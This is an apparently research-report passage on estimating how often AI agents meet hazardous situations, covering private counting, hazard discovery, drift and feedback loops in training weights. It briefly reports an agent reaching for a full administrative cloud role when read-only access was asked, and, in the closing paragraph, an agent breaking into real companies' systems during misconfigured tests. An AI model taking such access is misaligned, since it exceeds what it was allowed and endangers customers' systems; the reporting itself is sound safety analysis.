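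Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, limits the noise by scaling down each user's total contribution whenever it exceeds a fixed bound. Suppose 50 users meet one hazard each and one user meets 50, making 100 in total. The result depends on the bound:

| Most hazards counted per user | Average count | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
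| 1 | 51 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 55 | 7 |
| 50 | 100 | 71 |

No bound gives an accurate rate here, because the hazards are so concentrated. A low bound misses nearly half of them, and a high one adds too much noise. Agents' hazards seem likely to be concentrated too, since a customer that connects an agent to a live database may run the same job every night. For business traffic, the unit to protect may be a whole company with hundreds of thousands of sessions, which makes the problem worse.

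Dividing hazards into strata doesn't require more noise per count, provided each session belongs to only one stratum. But each count gets its own noise, which is a larger share of a small count. For a stratum with ten cases, the noise adds an error of 14%, compared with 32% from sampling. If a stratum has no cases, its noisy count is often negative. Rounding negative counts up to zero leaves an average of half a hazard in each empty stratum, so 100 empty strata would add about 50 nonexistent hazards to the total. The developer can avoid most of this bias by adding up the noisy counts before rounding.

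Each repeated count also weakens the privacy guarantee. If a developer publishes a new count every week at ε = 1 per user, the total ε for someone who uses the agent all year can reach 52, which is hardly any guarantee. One count per training run is much easier to protect than a daily dashboard.

### Discovering a hazard nobody has named

A developer can count only hazards that someone has thought of. Clio was built to find unexpected patterns, and researchers at Google have developed two systems that do similar work with differential privacy.

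*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds noise when it clusters conversations, then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that fall below a minimum. For each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then describes the cluster using only its most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversations. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on either model leaving out private information. But in the versions that build the keyword list automatically from private conversations, the list has only about 200 keywords for all topics, so it may leave out a rare hazard.

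*Calliope* (2026), by Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, drops the numerical clustering. A model writes a summary and a few keywords for each document, and the system counts the keywords with added noise. A model then proposes topics based on the common keywords, and the system assigns each document to a topic. It repeats the process within each topic to find narrower ones. In tests on public datasets such as banking questions and film reviews, judges could match documents to Calliope's topic descriptions more reliably than to Urania's. Urania's privacy guarantee covers one conversation and Calliope's covers one document, so neither covers all of a user's conversations.

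Calliope keeps a keyword only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold, because an unusual keyword could reveal that a particular document was in the data. Let *c* be the largest number of keywords that one document can contribute. For the noise that Calliope uses, the guarantee holds if the threshold is:

threshold = *c* × (1 + ln(*c*/δ)/ε), rounded up

With five keywords per session, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the threshold is 83. The table compares counting a named hazard with discovering an unnamed one at these settings, assuming that the model gives the same keyword to every session with the hazard and to no other session.

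| Hazardous sessions in the logs | Error that noise adds to a named count | Chance that the keyword passes the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | Less than 1 in 5 million |
| 50 | 2.8% | 0.06% |
| 80 | 1.8% | 25% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 98% |

Ten cases are enough to roughly estimate how often a named hazard occurs, but they would almost certainly not reveal an unnamed one. If an unnamed hazard occurs in one in a million sessions, the developer would need more than 80 million sessions to have an even chance of discovering it.

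If the developer chose the name "deleting live data" beforehand, publishing it reveals nothing about any session, so only the number needs noise. But when the name comes from the logs, publishing it reveals that someone had such a session. To protect that person, the system must suppress names that only a few sessions support, including those of the rarest hazards.

The difficulty is greater than the table suggests. A model might label one session "database deletion" and a similar one "dropped table", which splits the count. Cohen and colleagues also divide the total ε between levels of topics, and at each level between counting keywords and estimating topic sizes. With two levels, counting keywords at each level gets a quarter of the total, which raises the threshold above 300. If no keyword passes, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. These may include plausible hazards,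 but the developer could have asked the model for those without any logs.

A practical compromise is to look for new hazards in traffic that authorised staff may inspect, name them, and then count the named hazards in all other traffic. Sheahan's method for finding unknown misbehaviour and Clio's safety version could both contribute names. Fixed names are useful for counting because, as Razeghi shows, clusters found in one month's logs may not match those found in the next, and conversations about one concept may be scattered over several clusters, so cluster sizes don't give the concept's total. Importance weights also require each hazard to be defined the same way in the logs and in the training mix.

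The compromise misses hazards that occur only in hidden traffic. No consumer will connect an agent to a bank's payment system, so consumer logs won't contain examples of what could go wrong there. The bank's engineers could probably name the main dangers, and the developer could ask them before counting.

### Counting on customers' own systems

A hazard detector doesn't need to send sessions to the agent's developer if it can run where the customer already stores them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed systems that run safety checks this way. The systems were designed to detect misuse, so it is an inference that they could also count hazards.

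Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep activity data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials. They send any alerts to the customer without needing an Anthropic employee to review them. The system can find connections between events in different sessions and accounts that checking each request separately would miss. This could also help identify hazardous situations, because a command may look harmless until an earlier request shows that it applies to a live database.

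OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Customers get full alerts, while OpenAI sees only the category and severity unless a customer chooses to share more. If one category were "agent had write access to live data", the number of alerts in that category would be a hazard count. The developer would also need the number of tasks to calculate a rate.

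The developer could count hazards for training weights by sending every participating customer the same definitions and detector. Each customer would run the detector on its own sessions and return the number of tasks and of hazards of each kind, with noise added for privacy. If 100 customers each add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 events, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 14, which is 14% of a total of 100 hazards. Cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum could reduce that to 1.4, because the customers would then need to protect only the total.

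The customer's staff could also check the sessions the detector flags, which the developer's staff may not be able to do. Anthropic notes that people are still useful for clearing false alarms, and that customers in regulated industries want their own employees to do it. For rare hazards, this check may affect the estimate more than the noise does. Staff could also label a random sample of unflagged sessions to estimate how many hazards the detector misses.

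A simpler option is to run the detector on each request as it arrives and keep only the label. Providers already keep some labels without the content. Anthropic, for example, stores the results of its safety classifiers even under zero-retention agreements. But nobody can check a label after the content is gone, and a detector that sees one request at a time may miss what makes a situation dangerous.

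OpenAI's terms for one of its API services allow it, under an arrangement called Private Retention, to keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review. If the sample is random, OpenAI could use it to estimate how many hazards its flags miss, though it generally excludes the retained content from human review.

Customers would have to trust that the software on their systems counts hazardous situations and does nothing else. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali discusses technical ways to assure them of this, including confidential computing, which protects data while a program processes it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify which program is running. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A new version of a hazard detector would have to be verified again, and its error rates could differ from the old version's, making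 the two versions' counts hard to compare.

Participation would also be selective, because customers would choose it. Suppose half of the cloud agent's hidden traffic is added to the count, leaving 20% of all traffic hidden, and the rate in the visible 80% is 0.1%. The rate in the remaining hidden traffic would have to exceed about 0.7% before the agent should ask, compared with 0.4% when 40% was hidden. Without assumptions about the hidden traffic, the upper limit on the overall rate would still be about 20%, but the developer would have evidence about customers who were previously hidden. If their rate turned out to be close to the visible one, it would be harder to believe that the rate among customers who declined was seven times as high.

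## Whether old frequencies hold for a new agent

A complete set of logs would still cover only tasks that earlier users gave to an earlier agent. A new release can change both the tasks and the agent's behavior, so even an accurate rate from last year may not hold for the new agent.

### Hazards in the task and hazards of the agent's making

Some hazards are part of the task itself. If a user asks the cloud agent to remove old accounts from a live database, any agent that takes the job faces the danger. Other hazards depend on how the agent does the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it. An agent that chose a narrower role would have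 finished the same task without being able to damage the account.

Hazard counts from old logs mix the two kinds, which can build the old agent's habits into the new one's training. In the earlier example, a more thorough agent found live backups while freeing up disk space, which raised the hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.3% of deployed tasks. Suppose requests to free up disk space make up 2% of deployed tasks and 40% of the training mix. Suppose also that the old agent found live backups in 5% of these tasks and the new one finds them in 15%. The new agent then meets the hazard in 6% of all training tasks (15% of 40%).

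The developer can divide frequencies of hazards or frequencies of starting tasks:

| Basis of the weight | Weight on attempts that reach live backups | Hazard rate that training then assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the old agent's logs | 0.001/0.06, or about 0.017 | 0.1% |
| Starting tasks in the logs | 0.02/0.4 = 0.05 | 0.3% |

The cloud agent should ask when it sees the warning cue if the hazard rate is above 0.22%, so the two weights train opposite behaviour, and only the weight on starting tasks trains the right one. If the developer keeps recalculating the hazard-based weight during training, the assumed rate stays at 0.1% whatever the new agent does. If the agent searched even more recklessly, the resulting hazards would get a smaller weight. If it learned to leave the backups alone, the few hazards it still met would get a larger weight, which would cancel much of the credit for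 its caution.

The weight on starting tasks depends only on what users ask for. As the agent works through each task in training, its own behavior determines how often it meets hazards, so training can also teach it to avoid them.

Running the new agent on simulated starting tasks gives accurate frequencies only if each task includes the files, permissions and systems that come with the request. If the simulated accounts contain live backups more often than customers' accounts do, the agent will encounter them too often. The attempts must also be the new agent's own, because recorded attempts by the old agent would reflect the old agent's habits.

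Frequencies are harder to estimate for tasks that begin partway through. To save computation, a developer may start the agent with the backups already listed and the delete command one step away. No user sets that task, and how often the agent reaches that point depends on its own behavior. The developer could estimate the frequency by running the current version on ordinary requests in a simulation, but would have to repeat this as training changed the agent's behavior.

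### How fast use has changed

Setting weights on starting tasks removes the effect of the old agent's habits, but the weights still reflect the old users' habits. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole cause. Anthropic suggests that users were also building trust and setting more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

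The median turn stayed near 45 seconds throughout, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, so a developer who watched only typical use would have seen no change. If hazards occur mostly in the longest and least supervised work, their rate could double without affecting any ordinary measure of use.

Growth in the number of users makes the trend harder to interpret. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Claude Code's user base also doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Suppose experienced users account for half of all sessions, so that the average is 30%. If the number of sessions doubles and all the extra ones come from new users, the average falls to 25%, although nobody has become more careful. Once all the new users gain experience, it rises to 40%.

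The effect of more auto-approval on hazards depends on how well people were checking commands. In a controlled study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If real users stopped the same share, doubling auto-approval from 20% to 40% of sessions would raise the share of dangerous commands that get through only from 89% to 92%.

A change to the product could matter much more. The automated check stopped 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. If blocked actions count as unavailable, a session that moves from human approval to the check has about an eighth as many hazards, with the same model and requests. Not every session makes this move, because a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with permission checks bypassed and users can keep their settings.

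Heavy users may also come to account for most of the situations counted. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, found that the company's employees at the 99th percentile of use ran about 71 hours of agent turns a day, which takes several agents working at once. Customers used Codex far less, but use among the heaviest of them was also growing.

New tools can create hazards that old logs barely contain. For example, an agent can't send money to the wrong account until it has a way to pay. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* tracks public MCP servers, small programs that connect agents to outside services. The number that could make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 in January 2026. The full paper, Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), reports 1,578 a month later.

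These counts don't translate directly into hazard rates. The total number of published tools rose about 36-fold over the same 13 months, slightly faster than the number of payment servers, so payments may not have become a larger share of what agents do. Stein also doesn't observe whether anyone uses a tool after downloading it, and warns that the downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out. The share of downloads that went to tools for acting, rather than reading or analysing, may be more relevant. It rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months. If the hazard rate rose in proportion to that share, it would have grown 2.4-fold.

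Changes can also occur between releases. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked the measured quality of a deployed agent and found that most of the change came between batches with no logged release. Quality shifted in a few steps, including one in late May that nothing in the change log explains, while critical failures changed more gradually. The paper measures how well the agent did, not how often it met hazards, and unlogged changes to its settings may explain some of these changes. Still, a developer who re-estimates hazard rates only at each release could miss a change of this kind.

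### How much has stayed the same

The best evidence that old frequencies hold comes from OpenAI's forecasts. Changes in the conversations caused less error than faulty simulated environments, and on their own would have put the worst of 20 forecasts off by a factor of about 2.5. An error of that size makes it unclear which behaviour is best for the cloud agent only if the old rate was between about 0.09% and 0.55%. A hazard that occurs in 1 task in 10,000 (0.01%) is well below that range, so last year's figure would be good enough.

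Those forecasts covered only similar chat models. Williams and colleagues list factors that could shift traffic further, including new applications, world events, seasonal patterns, and new third-party tools and connectors. The spread of payment tools is an example of the last.

The evidence for change and for stability is compatible, because typical use of an established product seems to change slowly while the longest runs and the available tools change quickly. Last year's rate is therefore probably right to within a factor of two or three for hazards that come with familiar tasks, as long as the product's permissions and checks stay the same. It could be wrong by far more for hazards that depend on a new tool or on much longer runs.

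### When training on a rate changes the rate

Users may also change their behaviour in response to the agent. If the cloud agent asks too many questions, customers may keep it away from their live systems, which would lower the hazard rate. If it works quickly and seldom asks, they may connect it to more of those systems, which would raise it. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together shape how much autonomy an agent has in practice. That makes such feedback plausible, but Anthropic's figures don't show how strongly the hazard rate responds.

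*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of loop. In its example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's framework, every model produces its own distribution of data once it is in use. Repeated retraining means deploying a model, collecting the resulting data and fitting the next model to them. A model is stable if it is already the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model.

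Retraining is certain to settle if:

ε × β/γ < 1

The constant ε limits how far the data distribution moves for each unit of change in the model. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The ratio β/γ limits how far the retrained model moves for each unit of change in the data, where β is how sharply the slope of the loss can change and γ is how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round of retraining therefore changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the round before. If that factor is below one, the changes shrink towards zero and the model approaches a single stable point.

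The following loop is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the hazard rate would settle at 0.2%. When the developer trains on a higher rate, the agent becomes more cautious and some customers with live systems leave, so the next rate is lower:

next rate = 0.2% − *s* × (rate used in training − 0.2%)

The number *s* is the strength of the response and plays the part of εβ/γ. The developer trains each release on the latest measured rate:

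| Measurement | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180% | 0.180% | 0.180% |
| 2 | 0.210% | 0.220% | 0.230% |
| 3 | 0.195% | 0.180% | 0.155% |
| 4 | 0.203% | 0.220% | 0.268% |
| 5 | 0.199% | 0.180% | 0.099% |

The rate settles if the response is weak, alternates forever if *s* = 1, and swings more and more widely if *s* = 1.5, even though every measurement is exact.

The table assumes that caution increases smoothly with the hazard rate, but the cloud agent switches from not asking to asking at 0.22%. Suppose the rate is 0.1% when the agent asks on the cue and 0.3% when it doesn't. Training on 0.3% produces an agent that asks, which lowers the rate to 0.1%. Training on 0.1% then produces one that doesn't ask, which raises the rate to 0.3% again, so every release is wrong for the conditions it creates. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with no stable point.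 They also prove that when the loss is linear, retraining can fail to settle however weakly the data respond to the model. The cloud agent's expected loss is linear in its probability of asking, so even a weak response could keep it switching if that response moved the rate across 0.22%.

Their remedy is to add a penalty that gives the loss curvature. An entropy bonus might do the same for an agent, since it makes the agent's behaviour change gradually, though this is an inference.

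If customers respond in the opposite direction, the loop can settle on either of two behaviours. Suppose a careful agent, which asks, earns customers' trust, and its rate of hazardous situations is 0.3%. Suppose also that a careless agent, which doesn't ask, has accidents that make customers withdraw access, and its rate is 0.1%. Both behaviours are stable, and which one the developer ends up with depends on the starting rate. The careful agent loses 26,470 units per million tasks and the careless one 10,000, because customers trust the careful one with more dangerous work. These losses leave out the value of that work, so the lower loss may not be the better outcome.

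A stable model can also be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models lie close together if the loss curves strongly enough and doesn't respond too sharply to the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that without these conditions a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best, and gives a case in which retraining settles on the worst possible model. So a measured rate that has stopped changing doesn't show that the training weights are right.

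The theory fits agents imperfectly in two ways. It measures how much a model has changed by its parameters, but customers respond to its behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) comes closer by making the data depend on the model's predictions. The original framework also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, which isn't true of a product whose user base doubles in weeks.

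Using older data can make the feedback loop more stable. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges in a wider range of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. In the illustration with *s* = 1.5, suppose the developer trains each release from the third onwards on the average of the last two measurements. After 0.18% and 0.23%, the rate goes to 0.193%, 0.183%, 0.218% and 0.199%, and the swings gradually die away.

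### A starting belief and a staged release

A developer about to release a new kind of agent has no logs of it, but may have logs of a similar product. Suppose those contain 20 hazards in 200,000 tasks. Because the products differ, the developer counts each old task as a tenth of a new one, which gives a starting belief worth 2 hazards in 20,000 tasks, or 1 in 10,000. The developer then releases the agent to a small group of customers and finds 12 hazards in 50,000 tasks. Adding the counts gives the new estimate:

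(2 + 12) / (20,000 + 50,000) = 2 in 10,000

This is the mean of the updated beliefs, which is the right figure for setting weights if expected harm is linear in the rate. For a hazard that makes up 20% of the training mix, the weight doubles from 0.0005 to 0.001.

The discount of a tenth is a judgement that affects the estimate. With full trust in the old product's data, the estimate would be 32 in 250,000, or about 1.3 in 10,000. But full trust would have implied only about a 1% chance of finding 12 or more hazards in the 50,000 new tasks, so the products probably differ. With the discount, that chance was about 8%.

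Customers in a staged release may behave differently from later ones, even if they are chosen at random, because they are new to the product. Claude Code's users, for example, auto-approve about twice as often once they have experience. The developer can reduce this problem by following the same customers for several months. A trial with restricted permissions would also miss the hazards that the restrictions prevent, so the developer can lift them in stages and count again after each stage.

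During the trial, the developer should record the starting tasks that customers set as well as the hazards the agent meets. If the trial leads to more training, the agent's habits will change and the hazard count will go out of date, but the tasks may still be a good basis for the weights.

### How much history to keep

Once the agent has been in use for a while, the developer has to decide how far back to count. A long window contains more hazards, but its average describes an earlier period. Suppose the developer finds about 10 hazards a month and the rate rises each month by 5% of its current value. The average log in a window is half as old as the window is long, so a four-month window gives a rate about 10% too low:

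| Months of logs | Sampling error | Error from age | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 2.5% | 32% |
| 4 | 16% | 10% | 19% |
| 12 | 9% | 30% | 31% |

The best window here is a little over four months. Its length in months is roughly the cube root of 2/(*kg*²), where *k* is the number of hazards a month and *g* is the monthly change, so a developer with more data should use a shorter window. The smallest achievable error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of data, so halving that error takes eight times as many labelled tasks, compared with four times when the rate is constant.

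The table gives the error for today's rate, but the weights are for an agent that customers will use later. If the agent is released in three months and used for six, the midpoint of that use is six months away, and by then the rate will have risen by another 30% of today's value. No choice of window removes that error, so the developer has to project the trend or plan for a range of rates.

Discounting is a smoother alternative to a window. Each month, the developer multiplies the accumulated hazards and tasks by the same fraction and then adds the new counts. With a fraction of one half, the 14 hazards in 70,000 tasks from the earlier example become 7 in 35,000. If the next month brings 20 hazards in 50,000 tasks, the estimate is 27 in 85,000, or about 3.2 in 10,000. Without discounting, it would be about 2.8 in 10,000, and the latest month alone would give 4 in 10,000.

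Discounting older logs suits gradual change. If the company connects the agent to a payment system in June, logs from May contain no information about payment errors, and the developer should drop them for that stratum. Seasonal patterns are a reason to keep older logs, because last December may predict this December better than November does. Older logs also help when customers respond to the agent's behavior, because the rate can then swing between releases, and averaging over several releases damps the swings. Since drift calls for a shorter window and customer feedback for a longer one, a developer who can't tell which is causing the changes can't choose the window from their size alone.

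### Estimating frequencies as they shift

Labelling a fresh sample every week is expensive. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, follow changing frequencies using only unlabelled data after an initial labelled set. They start with a classifier and its confusion matrix. In each round they:

1. Run the classifier on a new batch of unlabelled examples.
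2. Estimate the true class shares from the predicted labels by black box shift estimation.
3. Reweight the losses on the original labelled data by those shares.
4. Adjust the model by one small step to reduce the reweighted loss.

The right step size depends on how fast the frequencies change, which nobody knows in advance. The algorithm therefore runs several copies with different step sizes and gives more influence to those with lower estimated losses. It needs only nine copies for 10,000 rounds.

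The guarantee concerns dynamic regret, the total loss beyond that of a learner who knew the true frequencies in every round and always chose the best model for them. Over *T* rounds, it grows at most in proportion to:

*V*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3)

*V* is the total movement in class shares over all rounds. The regret per round is proportional to the cube root of *V*/*T*, the average movement, similar to the cube root in the choice of window. The algorithm does not need *V* as an input to achieve this rate, and no algorithm can achieve a better one in the worst case. When the shares hardly move, the total regret instead has a limit proportional to √*T*.

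In tests on synthetic data with fast, irregular shifts, the algorithm had an error of 4.0%, compared with 7.8% for the initial model left unchanged. A second version uses past data to predict the next round's frequencies. When the frequencies switched back and forth in a regular cycle, predicting from the cycle lowered the error from 4.3% to 3.4%, while predicting from a window of recent data raised it to 4.7%. An agent whose hazards cluster around month-end billing runs might show the same pattern.

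The guarantee is too loose to determine the cloud agent's behaviour. If its hazard rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3% over 52 weekly rounds, *V* is only 0.004, so the √*T* limit applies. That limit allows an average regret of 0.14 per round, multiplied by a constant that grows with the largest possible loss. Asking and going ahead on the cue differ in value by less than 0.006 units per task at either rate. The proof also assumes a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, so it doesn't cover large neural networks.

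The estimation step is still useful. A developer could run a hazard detector on each week's logs, correct the counts with the confusion matrix and save the latest shares for the next training run. The developer could also borrow from the step-size method by keeping estimates from several window lengths and favouring those that best predicted the following week's flags. A change in the detector's false positive rate would look like a change in the hazard rate, so people would have to check some of the flags.

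Bai and colleagues assume that label shift holds and that every class appears in the initial labelled data. Both assumptions can fail for a new agent. If the agent reaches live databases by a different route, its hazardous sessions will look different from the old ones, and the detector may miss more of them. A new kind of hazard has no row in the confusion matrix, so the method will assign its cases to existing kinds or to ordinary work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into real companies' systems during misconfigured security tests. It also reported that it had never before tested an exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.
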